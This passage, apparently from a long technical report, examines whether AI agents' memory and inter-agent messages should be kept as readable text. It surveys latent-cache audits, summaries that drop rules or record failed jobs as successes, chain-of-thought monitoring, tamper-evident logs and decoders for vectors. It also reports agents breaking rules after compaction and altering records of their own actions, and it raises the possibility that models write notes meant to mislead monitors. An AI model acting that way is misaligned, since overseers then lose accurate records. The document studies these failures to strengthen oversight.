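The accuracy comparison is uneven because the fuser had training and the text exchange had none. With a Qwen2.5 model as the partner, the fuser had 478 million trained parameters, nearly as many as the 596 million in the model it was helping. Fu and colleagues tested how much this mattered by pairing Qwen3-0.6B with a copy of itself. These are the averages over the four tests:

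| Set-up | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B alone | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B alone, with further training | 41.5% |
| Written message from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.6% |
| Fused cache from a copy of Qwen3-0.6B | 46.4% |
| Fused cache from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.9% |

Cache-to-Cache added 11 points, but about 9.5 of them appeared even when the second model was a copy of the first and had nothing new to contribute. A different model did better than a copy, as Fu and colleagues point out, but only by 1.5 points. Most of the advantage over text seems to come from the trained fuser and the extra computation.

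*KVComm* (2025) passes the keys and values of only selected layers. It reports sending up to three times less data, with results comparable to, and sometimes better than, those of a baseline meant as an upper bound.

### Giving the receiver the wrong cache

A cache may help the receiving agent in a general way, such as by prompting it to answer in the right format, so a higher score doesn't show that the agent used the cache's contents. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested this by replacing the cache for one question with the cache for another. Both caches are equally well formed, so if the score stays the same, the specific content made no difference.

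The researchers first checked whether the test could detect real communication. They gave the sending agent four invented facts, such as which of several made-up names "keeps signal word zevrlel", and asked the receiver a multiple-choice question about them. The receiver could learn the answer only from the sending agent. They then ran the same test on ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problem alone. The table shows the results for LatentMAS with Qwen3-8B.

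| What the receiver got | Private facts | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The matching cache | 100% | 93.7% | 75.2% |
| Another question's cache | 11% | 93.7% | 74.8% |
| A cache of facts that could not answer the question | 24% | – | – |
| A cache filled with zeros | 2% | 93.0% | 60.5% |
| No cache | – | 93.0% | 64.2% |

The private-facts test shows that caches can carry information. With a cache that lacked the answer, the receiver scored 23% to 25%, about the same as guessing among four options. With another question's cache, it scored worse than guessing because it often used that question's facts, and about 64% of its answers would have been correct for that question. The effect appeared in all five models tested and also when ordinary prose replaced the list of facts.

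Using a matching cache made almost no difference on the benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues ran 500 questions five times for each combination of model and test. Across seven combinations of Qwen3 models and benchmarks, they established that the effect was smaller than 2.8 points in either direction. They chose that margin because Zou and colleagues had reported an average gain of 2.8 points over text. One combination, the 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, showed a small but real benefit of 1.5 points. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, they found no benefit but could not rule out an effect of 2.8 points or more.

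On MedQA, a cache helped even when it communicated nothing about the question. A cache from a different question raised the score by 10.6 points over no cache, and the matching cache added only 0.4 more. Part of the gain came from formatting. Without a cache, the receiver failed to give a recognisable answer to 554 of 2,500 questions, compared with 34 with the matching cache. A clearer written instruction might have achieved some of that gain.

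For these benchmarks, then, the accuracy gains are poor evidence that agents share richer thoughts through caches than through text, and weak evidence of how much a readability rule would hurt performance. If a cache from another question works equally well, an agent that has to write its message in words loses very little by leaving out what the right cache contains.

The audit doesn't show that text is better, because Cheng and colleagues did not compare a text team with a latent team. They put the private facts straight into the receiver's prompt, which also gave 100%, but only to check that the task worked. MBPP+ and HumanEval+ have too few problems for their 500-question design, so the 5.1-point gain on MBPP+ remains untested.

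*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) reports a similar audit with smaller samples and finds signs that the cache's content matters more on harder problems. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, LatentMAS raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 15 points. A cache from a different problem still gave a gain of 8.3 points, so 6.7 points depended on having the right cache. For the 8-billion-parameter model, only 1.9 of the 10 points gained depended on the right cache, and that could be chance. These results come from one run each on 60 and 40 problems, so the right cache's true contribution for the smaller model could be anywhere from about half a point to 12.5 points.

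Zhang and Emu also replaced the sender's cache with one the receiver made itself using the same amount of computation. On GSM8K with the smaller model, the receiver's own cache did at least as well. When that happens, the benefit comes from the extra computation, which doesn't require a second agent.

### Which part of the cache carried the facts

A LatentMAS cache contains the sender's prompt and its latent steps. When Cheng and colleagues ran the private-facts test in a mode that discards the cached prompts and passes on only the newest latent steps, accuracy fell to about 3.5%. This suggests that the receiver had been getting the facts from the cached prompt. However, the receiver also stopped giving valid answers most of the time, which may explain some of the drop.

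If so, the useful part of the handoff was an ordinary cache of readable text. Under a source-text rule, an operator who kept the prompt could pass on that cache. The latent steps are much harder for an overseer to accept, and there is weaker evidence that they carry facts between agents.

The other two systems passed on much less. With KVComm, which sent the cache from 11 of the model's 36 layers, the receiver answered 31.6% of the private-facts questions correctly when given the matching cache and 22.6% when given the cache from another question. With Cache-to-Cache, the figures were 23.0% and 22.7%, and Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of specific facts. That test used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, far larger than those in Fu and colleagues' main tables, so it doesn't overturn the original benchmark results. But good benchmark scores don't establish that a system can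 pass a specific fact, such as which employee was paid twice, to a second agent.

### Why the speed gains survive

Latent handoff saves time because the sender doesn't have to write a message and the receiver doesn't have to process it. It saves the same amount of time whether or not the receiver makes good use of the cache, so the audits don't undermine the speed results.

A fast cache handoff doesn't help if the receiving agent didn't need the cache. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 93.0% with no cache and 93.7% with the right cache. On ARC-Challenge, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 95.6% alone and 88.3% with the cache. In such cases, leaving out the other agents is fastest.

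Liu points out that handing off a cache helps only if it saves more time than the agents spend setting up the transfer, sending the cache, converting it to the receiver's format and loading it. The sending time is the size of the cache divided by the speed of the connection. Sending the payroll agent's 30,000-token memory to a second agent over a 10-gigabit network would take about 3.5 seconds. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, that is faster than writing a 1,000-token message, which takes ten seconds, but slower than writing an 80-token message, which takes less than a second. If both agents run on the same GPU, the transfer takes almost no time and the cache will usually be faster.

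Stored memory gains much less from this speed than live conversation between agents does. The payroll agent writes its progress file once, at the end of a session, when probably nobody is waiting. Agents that exchange long messages at every step have to wait for each one. A rule that covers only memory carried between sessions would therefore lose little speed, while a rule that also covers handoffs within a task could make some systems several times slower.

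### Learning through text

An agent can also build up experience in text. After each job it adds what worked and what failed to a playbook, which it reads before the next job. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it works with a hosted model whose weights the customer can't access. A developer can correct the playbook, and a new model can read it.

In an experiment by Fu and colleagues, a model scored 58.4% when it saw only the question and 63.4% when the prompt also contained worked examples. They then let the model read the examples and the question together but deleted the examples' part of the cache before it answered, and it scored 62.3%. Most of the benefit had passed into the cached question. This is good evidence that a cache can hold something useful from text that is no longer there, though the model did slightly better when it could still refer to the examples.

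ElasticMem also starts from text. Its memory items can be dialogue, passages from documents or "skill cards" that describe a procedure, and it then turns them into vectors. A fairer test of latent memory could therefore give one agent the cards as text and another the same cards as vectors, train both equally and compare them on new tasks. If the agent with vectors did better, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much performance is lost under a text-only rule.

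A company choosing a product may have to compare different models as well as different kinds of memory. Most latent methods need access to the model's internals, so the choice may be between a hosted model with a text playbook and an open-weight model with vectors. If the open-weight model is weaker, the vectors have to make up that difference before they offer any advantage.

### Questions to ask about a new result

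- *How good was the text baseline?* It should have the same information, the same amount of training and a warm prefix cache. In one of Zou and colleagues' comparisons, agents passed on only the last 128 tokens of their text and scored 85.5% on GSM8K. Their full text team scored 92.3%. A baseline can also be unfairly slow. Cache-to-Cache's largest speed-up, about 14-fold, came from a partner model that often ignored instructions and wrote very long messages.

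- *Did anyone swap in the wrong memory?* The test should include another example's cache or vectors, and also no memory at all. Without both, a reader can't tell whether the agent used the contents, benefited from having any cache or would have done just as well alone.

- *Can the agent recall exact details?* A good average score can hide lost names, numbers and prohibitions. Mistral-Nemo-12B answered about 85% of the private-facts questions correctly from a cache and almost 100% from text. A payroll agent that got one account number in seven wrong would be unusable.

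- *How large was the model?* ElasticMem, LatentMAS, Cache-to-Cache and both audits used models with at most 14 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues found smaller gains when the receiving model was larger, because it had less to learn from its partner. Results from a 0.6-billion-parameter model say little about an agent that can already work on a codebase for days.

- *What happens when the model changes?* Even a method that needs no training may not work on another model. Cheng and colleagues could not get LatentMAS to run properly on Llama-3.2-3B, where a single latent step per agent was enough to make the output incoherent. For stored memory, the test should include an upgrade to a new version and say whether anyone needed the source text to rebuild the vectors.

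- *How much training did it take, and how often must someone repeat it?* LatentMAS needs none. Fu and colleagues trained their fusers on 500,000 examples, and connecting more models means training more fusers. ElasticMem trains the answering model, the projector and the network that allocates vectors. A company that replaces its model every few months should count that cost each time.

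## Checking that a readable memory is complete and accurate

A rule requiring text memory ensures that a person can read the payroll agent's progress file, but not that the file is true or contains everything the agent needs. The file may leave out an instruction, report a result that never happened or fail to show how far the agent has got in the job, and still look like a well-written note. Work published in 2026 documents all three failures, mostly in the summaries that agents write when they compact a transcript.

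### Missing rules

Suppose the payroll company tells its agent on Monday morning never to email salary data outside the company. At noon the harness compacts the transcript, and the summary describes the bug in detail but omits the email rule. In the afternoon someone asks the agent to send a payroll file to an outside accountant, and it does. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often this happens.

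In each of Chen's nine tasks, the agent receives a rule, works through a long series of harmless steps and then gets a request it can't fulfill without breaking the rule. Five tasks use company policies that a model could not guess, such as a $100 spending limit. The other four use general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden action, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the transcript. Chen ran seven models 27 times in each condition.

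| What the agent had in its context | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule at all | 47% |
| The full history, including the rule | 0% |
| A summary of the history | 30% |
| A summary with the rule pinned beside it | 0% |

With pinning, the harness keeps the rule in a separate buffer and inserts it word for word after every compaction. Pinning added about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

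Violation rates varied widely around the 30% average. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59% of runs after compaction, while GLM-5.1 never did. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for company policies but by only 6 for safety norms, because models tend to refuse unsafe requests even without a rule. A company that tests its agent only on obviously dangerous requests could therefore miss the problem.

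To find the cause, Chen tested the agent on a GLM-5.1 summary that lacked the rule. The agent broke the rule 60% of the time, but never did so when Chen added the rule back. GLM-5.1 also obeyed the rule when given it in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so the length of the text did not cause the violations. The model that writes the summary matters more than the one that acts on it. On the company policies, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when working from its own summaries and in 53% when working from DeepSeek's.

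Chen set a tight word limit on the summaries, so these rates don't predict how often violations would occur in ordinary use. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. But the violation rate also rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds, and an agent that works for a week may go through many more. In LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, summarisation raised DeepSeek's violation rate from zero to 65% over 20 runs.

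Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full history. Pinning works only for rules that someone has written down. A forged operator message raised violations from zero to 17%, so the harness needs to verify who is changing a rule.

A missing rule is easy to detect if the company has a list of its rules, because the harness can search for each one after compaction. It's much harder to detect a missing detail that nobody knew would matter, such as the failed attempt to lock the payments table.

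### How much any summary can hold

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop et al., 2026) proves a limit on what a summary of a given size can preserve. It describes compaction as a game with two functions. The condenser turns the agent's history into a message of at most *B* bits before any question is asked. The interpreter then has to answer a question from the message alone. In a real agent, the condenser is the model call that writes the summary, and the interpreter is the later call that reads it.

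Computer scientists have long studied the same situation under the name of one-way communication. Alice knows the history, Bob knows the question, and Alice may send Bob a single message. The central theorem equates the two problems:

$$B_{\min}(\epsilon)=R^{\rightarrow}_{\epsilon}(\Pi)$$

Here *B*ₘᵢₙ is the size of the smallest summary that keeps the error at or below *ε*, and Π is the problem facing Alice and Bob. The right-hand side is the one-way communication complexity of Π, which is the length in bits of the shortest message that lets Bob answer with error at most *ε*. The proof is short because a summariser and a reader are equivalent to Alice and Bob. Known results about one-way communication therefore apply to agents.

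Suppose the payroll agent has seen a table showing which of 100,000 employees received a duplicate payment, and any combination is possible. Later, someone will ask about one employee. To answer correctly every time, the agent needs a summary of 100,000 bits, one per employee. Even if it may be wrong 10% of the time, a standard result shows that the summary still needs about 53,000 bits. A 1,000-token summary holds at most about 17,200 bits, so no summary of that length can give 90% accuracy, however well the model writes. But if the agent knows that only three employees received duplicates, it can name them in one line. The space a summary needs depends on what the history contains and what people will ask.

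The theorem also covers latent summaries, because the message can consist of any symbols, readable or not, and the interpreter can be any function. Thursday's fifty vectors therefore need at least 100,000 bits, the same minimum as a written note. Their raw capacity is about 3.3 million bits, so the theorem doesn't rule them out, but it also doesn't show that a trained compressor would keep the table intact. A written summary would need at least 5,800 tokens, and in practice more, because most sequences of tokens are not readable sentences.

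Restricting the form of a summary can make it larger. Tirmazi and colleagues prove this for methods that may only select pieces of the history. For some sets of questions, these methods need more space than methods that can write something new, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of items. Readable prose is also a restricted form, so it may also need more space for some questions.

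They tested Anthropic's compaction service on such a question. They put 15,000 items in the context and told the service that the summary would be used only to check whether an item was on the list. The service's answers were close to random guesses, and a control experiment traced the errors to compaction. A Bloom filter of the same size did much better. It is a table of bits, unreadable to people, that records which items are in a set but sometimes reports an item that isn't there. It's close to the best possible memory for this job.

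Few people would ask a prose summary to do this, however, and the payroll company can simply save the list as a file. The theorem limits only what an agent can answer from the summary alone, so it doesn't apply if the agent can search an archive *after* the question arrives. Writing a new summary of the whole history for each question would also avoid the limit, but Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes to write with Claude Fable 5. A search retrieves only the lines the agent needs, so a short summary with a searchable archive is a much safer form of text memory than a summary alone.

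### Results that nobody saved

A summary can also be wrong because it repeats misleading output from a script. Suppose the payroll agent starts a script to recalculate December's pay for 900 employees. The script prints "batch 1 done", but the harness stops it for running too long before it writes anything to the output file. The next summary lists batch 1 as finished, so the following session starts with batch 2.

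Tamba documented four cases of this kind from a single 48-hour project in July 2026, according to *Compaction as Epistemic Failure*, a blog post about OpenAI's Codex. One summary recorded two rounds of processing as successful, although the output file contained eleven error messages and no successful entries. A session running Claude Opus 4.6 inherited a false confirmation from an earlier session with Opus 4.7. These cases show that the failure happens, but four are too few to establish how often.

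The model had accurately reported what appeared on the screen, so a reader has no reason to suspect the summary. A reader can find the error only by opening the output file or checking the exit code, a number that shows how a program ended. An exit code of 143, for example, usually means that something outside the program sent it a signal to stop.

The post suggests running a small script after each command to check this code. If something killed the command, the script replaces the command's output with a warning before the model reads it. The script wouldn't catch a program that ends normally after writing half its data, so the agent should also open the file before it reports success. A better note in the payroll example would be "batch 1 printed as done, script killed, no rows in the output file". It's hardly longer than the false version, and the next session can act on it safely.

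### Losing the agent's place

An agent can also behave worse after compaction even when it could easily recover every missing fact. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent operates through software commands. If a summary omits something, the agent can usually look it up again in the app.

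At 590 points where compaction occurred, Min and colleagues restored the apps to the same state and ran the agent from two contexts. One contained the recent history word for word, preceded by any older summary, and the other contained the new summary and the latest raw step. They ran the agent from each context three or five times, for up to five actions per run and 4,640 runs in total. On the first action, agents working from the new summary had about 11 more blocked or failed actions per 100 runs than those working from the word-for-word history. They also repeated earlier commands more often, particularly from the second action on.

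The comparison gives each summary *s* a score at the compaction point *b*:

$$\Delta G_b(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[G\mid\text{new summary }s\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[G\mid\text{old context}\right]$$

*G* is the number of blocked or repeated actions in a short run. The subtraction is needed because agents also make some of these mistakes with the raw history. Min and colleagues' system, TRACE, uses the scores to choose between summaries and to improve the instructions for writing them, without changing the model. In their early results on AppWorld, TRACE beat existing compression methods.

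Other tests suggest that a summary obscures where the agent is in the task. Min and colleagues gave the agent a context from the moment before a task ended and sampled its next action. Under the tightest context limit, it finished in the required form 37.3% of the time from a summary, 60.6% from the full history, and 68.1% from a history without its oldest messages. Across whole tasks, however, dropping the oldest messages had a pass rate of 42.2% at that limit, against 72.8% for summaries. With looser limits, it matched or slightly beat summaries. Keeping both a summary and a good stretch of recent raw history looks like the sensible compromise.

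This failure is easy to miss in a single run. As Min and colleagues reduced the context, the gap widened between the number of tasks the agent solved at least once in two attempts and the number it solved both times. Their experiments don't show whether the summaries left out information, distorted the agent's progress or contained the right facts in a form the agent used badly. Slipstream, which the Codex post also describes, checks for such problems during the job. The agent continues from its original context while Slipstream prepares a summary and then compares it with what the agent did next. The post reports gains of up to 8.8 points on a test of fixing software bugs.

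### Text that could mislead on purpose

All these failures are accidental, but a model that knew about a monitor might also write text to deceive it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) tests whether current models could do this in their reasoning. Its evaluation, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain keywords. A model's score is the share of its reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

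The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often recognised in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer or had more reinforcement learning. One open model's score fell more than tenfold during that training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

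OpenAI treats these results as good news for monitoring, with reservations. Following an instruction about lowercase letters is only a stand-in for hiding a harmful aim, and OpenAI doesn't know why control is low or whether it will stay low. It said it will report the scores in the system cards of its future frontier models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The results are much less reassuring about stored memory. A progress file is ordinary output, which models control well. Almost any current model will write a file in lowercase if asked. So a model that can't disguise its reasoning might still write a misleading note, and a monitor that sees only the note can't notice that the reasoning contradicts it. This is a good reason to keep the reasoning that produced a note, at least for a while. Agents have also altered records of their own actions, so a company can't assume that the notes and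 history it finds afterwards are the originals.

### Whether security can rest on language

Some security researchers would say that all this effort is misdirected, because a company should never let its security depend on what a model writes. *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (2026) starts from evidence that a model's written output can be an unreliable guide to its internal computation, and extends that doubt to linguistic features that researchers extract from the model's internals. On this view, even a complete archive of the payroll agent's notes and reasoning might not reveal why it acted.

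*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it. Instead of relying on the agent's memory, the payroll company could have its payment system block any second payment to the same employee for the same month, which would work even if everything in the memory were false.

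The objection is right that a readable memory can't guarantee safe behaviour, and a company that removed its payment limits because its agent's memory was readable would be less safe than before. But a limit stops only what someone thought to forbid, while a readable record can reveal problems that nobody expected, such as an agent that pays the right people from the wrong account. Korbak and colleagues accept that monitoring a chain of thought will miss some misbehaviour, but still recommend it alongside other safety methods. OpenAI uses this monitoring alongside safety training, behavioural tests and reviews of agents' code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise calls for system-level security in addition to existing work on models.

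An imperfect record is therefore worth having if the other safeguards stay in place and would fail for different reasons. The objection is also not a reason to prefer latent memory, because vectors give an investigator less to check than a note does, and any words a decoder recovers from them may also be incomplete or inaccurate.

### Restarting the agent from its text

No established standard exists for testing an agent's memory. The three checks below are proposals based on the experiments above. A company should run them on a copy of its system that cannot send real payments.

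One check is to restart the agent from its text alone and compare its performance. It adapts the paired runs of Min and colleagues to memory between sessions:

1. Save the agent's complete state, and the state of the software it works on, at the end of a session.
2. Start one copy with everything the harness normally carries forward, including any vectors, retained caches and encrypted items.
3. Start another copy with only the files a person can read, and a third with no memory.
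4. Give all three the same next job, and record whether they succeed and how many actions fail or repeat earlier work.

In an example with invented numbers, the payroll company runs the check on 100 separate jobs. The agent completes 84 with its full state, 71 with text alone and 40 with no memory. The full state therefore adds 44 completed jobs, and the text accounts for 31 of them, or about 70%. The other 13 depend on something a reader of the files wouldn't see.

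Chance could explain part of that gap. Suppose that 18 jobs succeed only with the full state and 5 only with text, while the two copies get the same result on the remaining 77. The standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{\sqrt{18+5-(18-5)^2/100}}{100}\approx 0.046$$

The true gap is then probably between 4 and 22 percentage points. If a rule allowed a gap of up to 5 points, the agent would fail on the best estimate, but 100 jobs would be too few to be confident of that. With 400 jobs and the same proportions, the range would narrow to roughly 8 to 18 points, and the agent would clearly fail.

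The company could then read the 18 cases where the agent succeeded only with the full state. It might find that the notes record what worked but omit the agent's failed attempts. Changing the instructions for writing notes could fix that, and the company could repeat the check to see whether it did.

A small gap doesn't prove that the memory is good. An agent that can look everything up again may complete the job with poor notes, as in AppWorld. The company should therefore count repeated actions and include some questions that can be answered only from the memory. The check also can't detect a false note that doesn't affect the next job.

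### Editing one memory

If the agent works from its readable memory, changing a line of that memory should change the agent's behavior. Chen's experiment with the missing rule is a good test to copy because Chen changed one part of the summary, left the rest alone, and then restored the original.

Suppose the payroll agent's notes tell it to refer any payment above $5,000 to a manager. The developer makes two copies of the agent, changes the figure to $3,000 in one copy's notes, and asks both to make a payment of $4,000. Only the edited copy should refer it. If the edited copy pays without asking, it may be ignoring its notes, or the old figure may survive in another file, a vector or the model's weights. The developer should run each version several times, since models don't always make the same choice. A third copy, with the sentence reworded but the figure left at $5,000, would show whether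 rewording alone changes the agent's behavior.

If the developer changes a note so that it names the wrong function as the cause of a bug, a careful agent may check the code, notice the mistake and ignore the note. The test would then appear to fail even though the agent did good work. Changing an arbitrary figure that appears only in the note avoids this confusion.

The same method can test deletion. If the company erases an employee's details from the notes and the agent can still use them, the deletion was incomplete. A successful edit proves less. It shows that the agent used the edited line, but not what else it used.

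### Keeping a log the agent cannot change

Both of those checks test whether the memory works, but an auditor can establish whether it's true only by comparing it with a separate log of what happened. The harness should write this log, adding an entry for each message, command, result and exit code, and for the text before and after each compaction. The agent can read the log but has no permission to change it. This implements DeChant's rule against agents editing their memories.

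A chain of fingerprints can reveal later changes. A hash function turns any entry into a short number that is practically certain to change if the entry does. For each new entry *eᵢ*, the harness computes

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\Vert\,e_i)$$

where *H* is the hash function and the bars mean that it joins the previous fingerprint to the new entry. If someone alters an entry from Tuesday, every fingerprint after it stops matching. The company should send the latest one to an outside party each day. Otherwise, anyone who controlled the log could change an entry and recompute the whole chain.

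The chain doesn't prevent false entries, so the harness has to record what it ran and what came back, and must not rely on the agent's description of either. The chain also can't detect an action taken outside the harness, so the company should compare the log with records from the payment system and the bank.

With such a log, an auditor can measure accuracy by taking a random sample of statements from the agent's notes and calculating the share that the log supports. To measure completeness, the auditor can pick out instructions, failures and decisions in the log that later work depends on, and calculate the share that appear in the notes. The first check would expose the claim that batch 1 had finished, and the second would expose the missing email rule.

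## Permitting latent memory with a decoder or a text copy

A regulator might prefer DeChant's principle of interpretable memory to a text-only rule because it would let developers use latent memory where it helps, as long as someone could reliably turn the payroll agent's fifty vectors back into words. The company could use memory designed for decoding, apply a general-purpose decoder to the agent's existing vectors, or keep a written record alongside them. In each case, someone has to show that the words match what the vectors hold.

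### Memory built to be turned back into text

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NextMem*, describe a latent memory that a decoder can expand into the original passage. They start from Qwen3-8B and train two small sets of added weights, one for encoding and one for decoding, in two stages:

1. The model reads a passage followed by a marker and learns to copy the passage out. The weights from this stage become the decoder, and the researchers freeze them.
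2. The encoder starts as a copy of the decoder. It reads a passage and produces one vector, which replaces the first 16 tokens, and the frozen decoder has to write out the missing tokens. The encoder then learns to replace the first 32 tokens with two vectors, and so on for 15 rounds.

Because the decoder is frozen, the encoder has to produce vectors that the decoder can already use. The finished system stores up to 240 tokens as 15 vectors, a ratio of 16 to 1. At that rate, the payroll agent's 30,000-token memory would need 1,875 vectors. Compressing it into fifty vectors would be a ratio of 600 to 1, so NextMem's accuracy doesn't indicate how well anyone could decode them.

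Zhang and colleagues scored the decoded text by its word overlap with the original, where 1 is a perfect match. Across five datasets, NextMem's scores ranged from 0.855 on passages from English exams to 0.982 on short extracts from Wikipedia. An earlier compressor, ICAE, scored between 0.608 and 0.789 on the same datasets.

Word overlap is a lenient measure for a payroll agent, since one wrong account number in a 200-word passage lowers it by only about half a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues also give examples of the errors, using descriptions of a woman named Alice. At 91 words, the decoded version was almost identical to the original. At 190 words, near the system's limit, the decoder changed her home from Los Angeles to San Francisco and her cat to a rabbit. The 263-word description, which exceeded the limit, said that Alice was severely allergic to peanuts, but the decoder wrote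 that she "has no dietary restrictions".

They then tested whether a model could answer questions from the memory:

| What the model received | HotpotQA | SQuAD | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original text | 93.5% | 93.4% | 69.9% | 69.7% |
| Text decoded from the vectors | 80.7% | 75.7% | 54.1% | 54.0% |
| The vectors themselves | 51.8% | 32.2% | 28.7% | 19.7% |

The model did far better with the decoded text than with the vectors. An agent that reads decoded text is fairly transparent, because an overseer can log exactly the words it reads. But decoding removes most of the reason for using vectors. The model has to write the passage out and then read it, which takes more computation than reading stored text. The vectors also take up more disk space than the text. Even after Zhang and colleagues compress each number to four bits, 15 vectors occupy about 35 KB, while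 the 240 tokens they replace occupy about 1 KB.

ICAE shows the opposite pattern. Its vectors are harder to decode, but a model that used them directly answered 85.7% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. The comparison is rough because ICAE used 128 vectors and a different base model. Zhang and colleagues still see a trade-off between how accurately vectors can be decoded and how well a model can use them directly. If that trade-off persists, a rule requiring decodable memory would itself reduce performance.

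### Decoders for vectors that nobody designed to be read

A natural language autoencoder is meant to put a model's existing hidden states into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, takes a hidden state from a single token and writes a short explanation of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and tries to reproduce the hidden state.

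Both copies first train on summaries that Claude wrote of the text behind each hidden state. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here *h* is the original hidden state, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average hidden state. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

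The strongest evidence that the explanations mean something comes from editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the explanation to describe a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's hidden state. The model then switched to rhymes such as "mouse" and "house", but only about half the time. Explanations also led the researchers to faulty training data that had made an early version of Opus 4.6 answer English questions in Russian.

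Another test used a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. An AI auditor with the autoencoder uncovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Auditors without the autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time. The autoencoder clearly helped, but auditors using it still missed the motive in most attempts.

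Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied hidden states from a model reading and writing ordinary text, not stored memories. A separately trained compressor produced Thursday's vectors, so the payroll company would probably have to train a new autoencoder on them. At roughly 500 tokens per explanation, explaining fifty vectors would take 25,000 output tokens and cost about $1 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. Explaining one hidden state for every token of a 30,000-token transcript would take 15 million output tokens and cost about $600.

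Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is simpler and gives a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to the hidden state at layer *ℓ* affects the final layer at the same position and later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*ₗ for the layer, and then compute

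$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The model uses the matrix *W*ᵤ to turn its final hidden state into a score for each token. The words at the top of the list are those the hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", though neither appeared in the output.

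Gurnee and colleagues also changed what the model reported. They asked it to think of an item, such as a sport, and swapped that item's lens vector with another item's. The new item was then among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. This validates using the lens to find what a model is ready to report, which is only part of what it has stored.

The lens mostly covers concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. The part of a hidden state that it can describe never accounts for more than 10% of the variance, and the rest can still affect what the model writes. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a story set in the past, it used the right tense without the word "past" appearing in the lens. The word appeared only when the researchers asked when the events happened. An overseer who finds nothing about salaries in a lens reading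 therefore can't conclude that the vectors contain no salary information.

A list of words also loses the relations between them. "Lock", "payments" and "failed" could mean that locking the table failed to stop the duplicates or that the lock made payments fail. The lens is more useful as an alarm, since *Anthropic's J-Lens* finds that monitoring a small set of words adds almost no overhead while the model writes. It may not work on every model, as *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

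### When a fluent decoding is wrong

"No dietary restrictions" looks ordinary, and only a reader with the original text would know that it was a dangerous mistake. When latent memory has no source text, an overseer has nothing to check the decoder's output against.

A good reconstruction score doesn't show that a decoder's text is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one from Claude's normal summaries and one from summaries that Claude had filled with false statements. The second explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the first, but a judge model found only 0.7% of its claims about the text to be true. The normal autoencoder's claims were true only 7.6% of the time, and reinforcement learning had reduced that figure from 21%.

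One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that reconstruction depends mostly on that part of the explanation. False claims may also follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. For example, an explanation that always names the wrong animal is still informative if each wrong animal corresponds to a particular right one.

That experiment used a small, fairly old model and a small dataset. The same post gives much better figures for Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6, whose claims were true 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. An investigator could reasonably infer from such a decoding that a memory concerns duplicate payments, but not which employee received one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and found that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were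 more likely to be true. These figures cover claims about the input text, which researchers can check. Nobody knows how often claims about what the model has concluded or intends are true.

### DiffusionGemma's latent steps

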